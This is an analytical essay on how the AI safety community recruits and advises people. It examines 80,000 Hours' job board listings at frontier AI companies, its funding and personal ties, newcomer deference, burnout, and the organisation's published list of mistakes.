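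Researchers examined four activities in the AI safety community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthen each other. They give the example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job at a technology company to work on the risk. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Once people like her work in companies, universities and government, they spread the community's ideas to a wider public, which can then supply new recruits.

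Ahmed also interviewed people in the field, and said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that most were very earnest and that not all identified as effective altruists. Much of the research appears on forums without peer review, and people build on one another's work very quickly because they share a sense of urgency. She also met people who wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they mainly liked the community. This suggests that some people join for the community and adopt its priorities later, which a survey about persuasive articles would probably miss.

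Other reporting supports parts of this account. Transformer describes researchers, funders and employers who live in the same few cities and often work together, share homes or date one another, and reports that these ties help them collaborate quickly. Any young discipline trains people in common ideas and hires from its own courses, and a close community can still be right about the danger. But the study gives a reason to be careful when many people in the field agree, because they may have learned the same view from the same sources.

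A reader on LessWrong found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't tell what the main finding was. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) praises the description and repeats its warning that the community could become an intellectual monoculture, but criticizes it for setting no minimum standards for research. The 2026 paper proposes its own, such as requiring researchers to share their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

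The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that contributors to the issue reviewed one another's papers. Earlier reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative about computing researchers or too quick to generalise. The editors replied that the papers rested on historical and sociological evidence and that the field discouraged criticism. They may be right, but contributors who share a critical view of the industry are not the most demanding reviewers of one another's work. Ahmed is openly sceptical of much of the field, although she told Overthink that she wouldn't discard everything it works on.

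The study doesn't measure how many people changed careers or whether they reduced any risk, but it does point to a problem with the surveys that try to. Nora learned largely from 80,000 Hours and its allies which jobs do the most good, and she now answers a survey about whether 80,000 Hours helped her do more good. If the advice was mistaken, she may still believe it and answer yes.

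## How far can the advisers be trusted?

Someone who learned most of what they know about AI careers from 80,000 Hours has few independent ways to check its advice. The longest-running argument about whether it deserves trust concerns its job board, which lists vacancies at frontier AI companies.

### The dispute over the job board

In July 2024, Raemon asked 80,000 Hours and similar services to stop listing jobs at OpenAI, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. One reason was that OpenAI had broken a promise of computing power to its safety team, which it had since disbanded. Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought this took unusual skill and a lot of background knowledge, and that a public job board was the wrong way to find such people.

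Conor Barnes, who runs the board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. He kept the listings anyway, saying that the board recommends particular jobs and doesn't endorse employers. The board had recently cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, and each one linked to the 80,000 Hours review of company jobs. Before that change, as late as February 2024, a colleague had written that a non-safety job at an AI company could be the best step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs.

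Several commenters thought the disclaimers would fail because the job board advertises its jobs as "handpicked" in its tagline. One argued that anyone who could do useful safety work at OpenAI already knows about the company, so a listing mostly affects people who were hesitating. That objection is hard to answer because it holds even if the job is worth doing.

Another commenter asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI called ordinary product work "alignment". He answered that he didn't expect the company to lie outright in describing its teams, and that he would reconsider if a team's published research didn't match its description. The test is fair but slow, since a team can publish suitable papers while spending most of its time on products.

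A little evidence suggests that users misread the 80,000 Hours job board. The board mixed high-impact jobs with jobs meant to build career capital, without marking which was which. In a Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% said that they hadn't known this and that it mattered. The sample was small and self-selected. The person who ran the poll considered the problem mostly solved in September 2023, after 80,000 Hours changed the board, but wrote in August 2026 that the board was misleading again.

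### Did the advice draw people away from universities and government?

The dispute resumed in 2025, when 80,000 Hours released its film about *AI 2027*. An academic who works on AI governance followed the film's links to the job board and found that three of the top five vacancies were at AI companies.

The academic's main complaint was that in the years before, 80,000 Hours had recommended safety and governance jobs at these companies, which gave the most ethically motivated people permission to take them. Some would otherwise have put up with a university's low pay and insecurity, and could have advised governments or criticised the companies from outside. Funders then lost interest in academic work too. The academic spoke partly from experience, having co-written a report with OpenAI staff and come to trust the company more as a result. At the time, neither the academic nor those staff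 knew about the exit agreements that OpenAI used to silence people who left.

This is a well-placed person's impression, and it doesn't include a count of how many people changed course. High salaries would have attracted many of them anyway. The job board alone can't have persuaded many people, since 80,000 Hours can trace few placements to it. The organisation's reviews and advising calls may have mattered more, by making company jobs respectable among people who had doubts. But losing even a small number of people could be serious, because few both understand frontier AI well enough to advise a minister and have no ties to the industry.

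The academic suggested putting company jobs in a separate category, or asking users a few questions first, as brokers do before selling a risky investment. In the same discussion, Barnes said the board would never list a job it thought harmful in the hope that a reader would do less harm than the next applicant. He might list a job where the average recruit would make the world worse but an 80,000 Hours reader would make it better, which assumes a lot about the readers. He couldn't think of an example of such a job.

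In 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board still lists 39 open roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, with the note "AI safety, policy & security roles only". The main entries for the American and British governments have 29 between them, and the nonprofit Redwood Research has five. Large companies naturally have more vacancies, but a newcomer browsing the list could easily conclude that most of the work happens at these companies.

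The note is also broader than the rule Barnes described for OpenAI in 2024, because it includes policy jobs. One complaint in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* had been that some of the policy jobs on the board looked like lobbying. The board's directory describes the three companies in identical words, so a reader can't tell from it which of them Barnes had lost confidence in.

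### Shared money and friendships

Most of the people who give this advice, pay for it or hire its readers know one another. 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million by January 2026, over £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving, according to its page *Our donors*. No other donor on the list gave more than £2 million. One grant listed by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was for $6.6 million in October 2024, equal to about two-thirds of what 80,000 Hours spent that year. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the nonprofits on the 80,000 Hours job board and advertises its own vacancies there.

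80,000 Hours would find it awkward to tell readers that its main funder backs the wrong research, though that doesn't show it has ever withheld such criticism. It says it has taken no corporate donations in exchange for promotion. But its list of donors includes anonymous ones, one of whom gave between £1 million and £2 million, so readers can't check whether any of them work at an AI company.

The ties to Anthropic are mostly personal. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president.

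Asking whether someone is an effective altruist won't reveal much about such ties, so it is more useful to ask about money and relationships. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies any link to the movement, though many regard him as a key figure in its early days. According to Transformer, he has signed the movement's best-known pledge, to give away a tenth of one's income.

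Organisations that may receive donations from Anthropic's staff have very different rules, as Transformer found in March 2026:

| Organisation | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Takes none from the companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell, which publishes Transformer | Takes none from frontier companies or their employees |
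| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No published policy on donations from companies' employees |

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that depending on money from Anthropic shares makes a research group less able to say that Anthropic should face limits, even if everyone involved is honest and Anthropic is behaving well. The contributor predicted that within five years, money from those shares would exceed 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. The contributor would admit to being wrong if most of the funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

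Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the broader charge that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. That alone isn't damning, because a cancer charity mostly pays cancer researchers, and a neglected field has few other people to pay. But cancer researchers eventually have to show that patients live longer, while nobody can observe a catastrophe that safety research prevented. Funders therefore rely on the judgement of experts, who are often the grantees' colleagues and friends.

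Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to disclose certain close relationships. This can stop someone from quietly funding a partner or housemate, but it doesn't bring in reviewers who see the problem differently. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post about the expected donations, warns that applicants may become less honest as they compete for Anthropic employees' attention. The post says people in the movement have been unusually frank with funders and managers, a benefit that would be easy to lose.

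80,000 Hours lets podcast guests review an episode before release and cut whatever they like. This helps nervous guests speak freely, but as one forum user pointed out, it also gives a company's press office a chance to edit what an employee said.

### Do newcomers defer too much?

80,000 Hours tells people not to defer to it. The mistakes listed in its *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make* include taking the organisation's rankings too seriously and being unwilling to think things through for oneself. In *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours published in full the views of 11 experts on capabilities jobs, and warned that some may contradict its own advice. This suggests that it does not want obedience, although it did choose experts whose work it respected.

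The warnings don't seem to be enough. In early 2020, a staff member at 80,000 Hours informally polled several highly engaged effective altruists about what the organisation believed, then asked its staff. The outsiders overestimated how highly it valued AI careers, relative to other work for the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the community working on AI as it did. The poll was tiny, but the outsiders followed the organisation closely, so some readers were probably deferring to views that nobody there held.

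Correcting such impressions is difficult. 80,000 Hours considered announcing that most effective altruists should not work on AI, but it feared the message would spread in a much stronger form than it intended, as had happened with an earlier post about earning to give. It promoted other careers instead. By July 2022 it thought its recent content had, if anything, underemphasised AI.

Apart from that poll, the evidence of deference is mainly impressions, including what Ahmed heard in her interviews. It's easier to show that a few people's judgements shape what everyone else sees. In July 2026 the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board decided to stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) says that year's AI models had improved faster than the manager expected, and calls the situation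 "all-hands-on-deck".

The manager consulted colleagues and other organisations, wrote that "we could be wrong" and linked to three other job boards. According to the announcement, 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on AI jobs since the organisation changed its strategy in 2025. But that share may be high partly because people with other priorities had a year to go elsewhere.

Junior jobs at global health and animal charities stay on the board mainly because 80,000 Hours hopes that people will build skills there and later move to AI. The manager promised to make this reason clearer to users. Someone who wants a long career in animal welfare should not read such a listing as a recommendation of that career.

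### Advice that helps the field and hurts the person

A field can gain from having 200 applicants for every job even if the 199 who are turned down suffer. When a forum user asked why qualified people kept being rejected, Barnes pointed to the shortage of managers and added that many jobs need both particular skills and deep familiarity with effective altruism or AI safety. That is probably accurate, but it also gives advisers reason to be careful about telling everyone that the field urgently needs them.

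Sometimes the harm came from carelessness. For about three years, 80,000 Hours had a form on its website for people interested in specialising in China, and around 200 people filled it in. Some probably thought they had applied for its main advising service and been turned down without a reply. 80,000 Hours later found about five forms that nobody was monitoring carefully.

The evidence on exhaustion and narrowed interests is anecdotal. One LessWrong user wrote that a number of people had said their work on effective altruism or AI safety had cost them the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. The user guessed that this usually made them less useful to AI safety in the long run. Someone asked roughly how many people that was, which matters because a handful of acquaintances can't show how common the problem is. Reactions to the *AI 2027* film also varied. One viewer felt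 dread because there was nothing they could do about it, while another, who had been avoiding the subject for the sake of their mental health, found the film approachable.

A survey could measure this in a way that ratings of advising calls can't, but it would have to include people who burned out and left, and they are the hardest to reach.

Moral pressure is easier to document because advisers create some of it in writing. The list of ten mistakes includes feeling obliged to work directly on AI immediately, or to have the greatest possible impact right now. That advice is hard to follow when one also reads that all hands are needed on deck. Both can be true, since a field may need many more people while a particular student still needs three years of training, but an anxious reader will probably remember the urgent call better than the advice not to rush.

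80,000 Hours has conceded part of this. Replying on the forum to criticism based on interviews, Koehler thought it was reasonable to say that the organisation encourages some people to give up too much personal fit for impact. In 2019, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had paid too little attention to its effect on the movement's culture. Suggestions from a leaders' meeting that year included showing more warmth and appreciation, and doing more to encourage people to have a rich life outside doing good.

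### What 80,000 Hours admits it got wrong

80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* is a long public list going back to 2012. Some entries are trivial, such as an error that may have given 1,700 people free books without a newsletter subscription. Others concern people who followed its advice:

- Before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the dangers of some biological research. The person advised published work to further their career, and later regretted it because it might help someone develop dangerous technology.
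- In 2017 its advisers set the academic standard for safety researchers too low, according to experts it consulted a year later. Those experts wanted people who could get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten, but wasn't confident enough to tell the people it had already advised to switch.
- Its career guide led some readers into consulting and technology start-ups, which it considered rarely the best start for someone focused on its top problems. It noticed in 2017 but took about a year to add a warning to the page.
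- In 2018 it overstated its effect on its most valuable career changes by about a factor of two.

The last error came to light because Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, questioned some of the people involved and found that several gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had given itself. In this case, a close relationship with a funder led to a better check than any outsider could have made, but the organisation's own evaluation had missed a large error in its favour.

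The most damaging entry on 80,000 Hours' mistakes page is about Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it had held up as a model of earning to give and interviewed on its podcast. After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours removed most references to him, kept the old profile for the record and changed how it vets such stories. Its donor page shows that he gave it between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, and that his trading firm, Alameda Research, gave between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. So 80,000 Hours had promoted one of its own larger donors, and the entry doesn't mention the gifts.

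Few people foresaw the fraud at FTX, and it would be harsh to blame a careers charity for missing what professional investors also missed. Its advice on OpenAI is harder to excuse because critics gave warnings. In May 2023, a year before the exit agreements became public, one of them wrote to 80,000 Hours that applicants were getting no warning about the company's risky behaviour. The academic who criticised the job board says that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, had to give up 85% of his family's wealth, at least temporarily, to be free to criticise the company.

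The newest section of 80,000 Hours' mistakes page covers 2021 and 2022, and none of its headings mentions OpenAI. 80,000 Hours may not regard its OpenAI job listings as a mistake, since Barnes still expected the remaining jobs to be good. But it did narrow the listings and rewrite its review, and the mistakes page doesn't explain why.

The list is good evidence that 80,000 Hours will publish embarrassing facts, which most advisers in this field don't do in such detail. It's weaker evidence that the advice is now reliable. The organisation chooses what to include and says the list isn't exhaustive. The same kind of error also recurs. Readers acted on simplified or outdated versions of its views about earning to give, replaceability, career capital and then AI.

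### Questions to ask an adviser

An adviser who is asked "Who pays you?" should mention salary, shares, close relationships and any work for employers. Since 80,000 Hours also recruits for employers, someone on a call with one of its advisers could ask whether the adviser's colleagues are trying to fill the job being discussed. A conflict of interest doesn't make advice wrong, but it is a reason to get a second opinion from someone with different funding, such as a civil servant or an academic outside the movement.

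A good answer to "What would change your mind?" names something that could happen. Barnes said which evidence would make him stop listing a team's vacancies, and the forum contributor gave percentages and a date. An adviser who says only that they are open to new evidence hasn't answered the question.

A career-changer can ask advisers what happened to the people who followed their advice. The answer should include those who never found a job, those who regretted the one they took and those who left the field. In a parable posted on the forum, a commenter compared effective altruism to a city that wished departing residents well "and did not study where they went". Testimonials won't provide this information, but a career-changer can ask to speak to two former advisees, including at least one who has since left the field.
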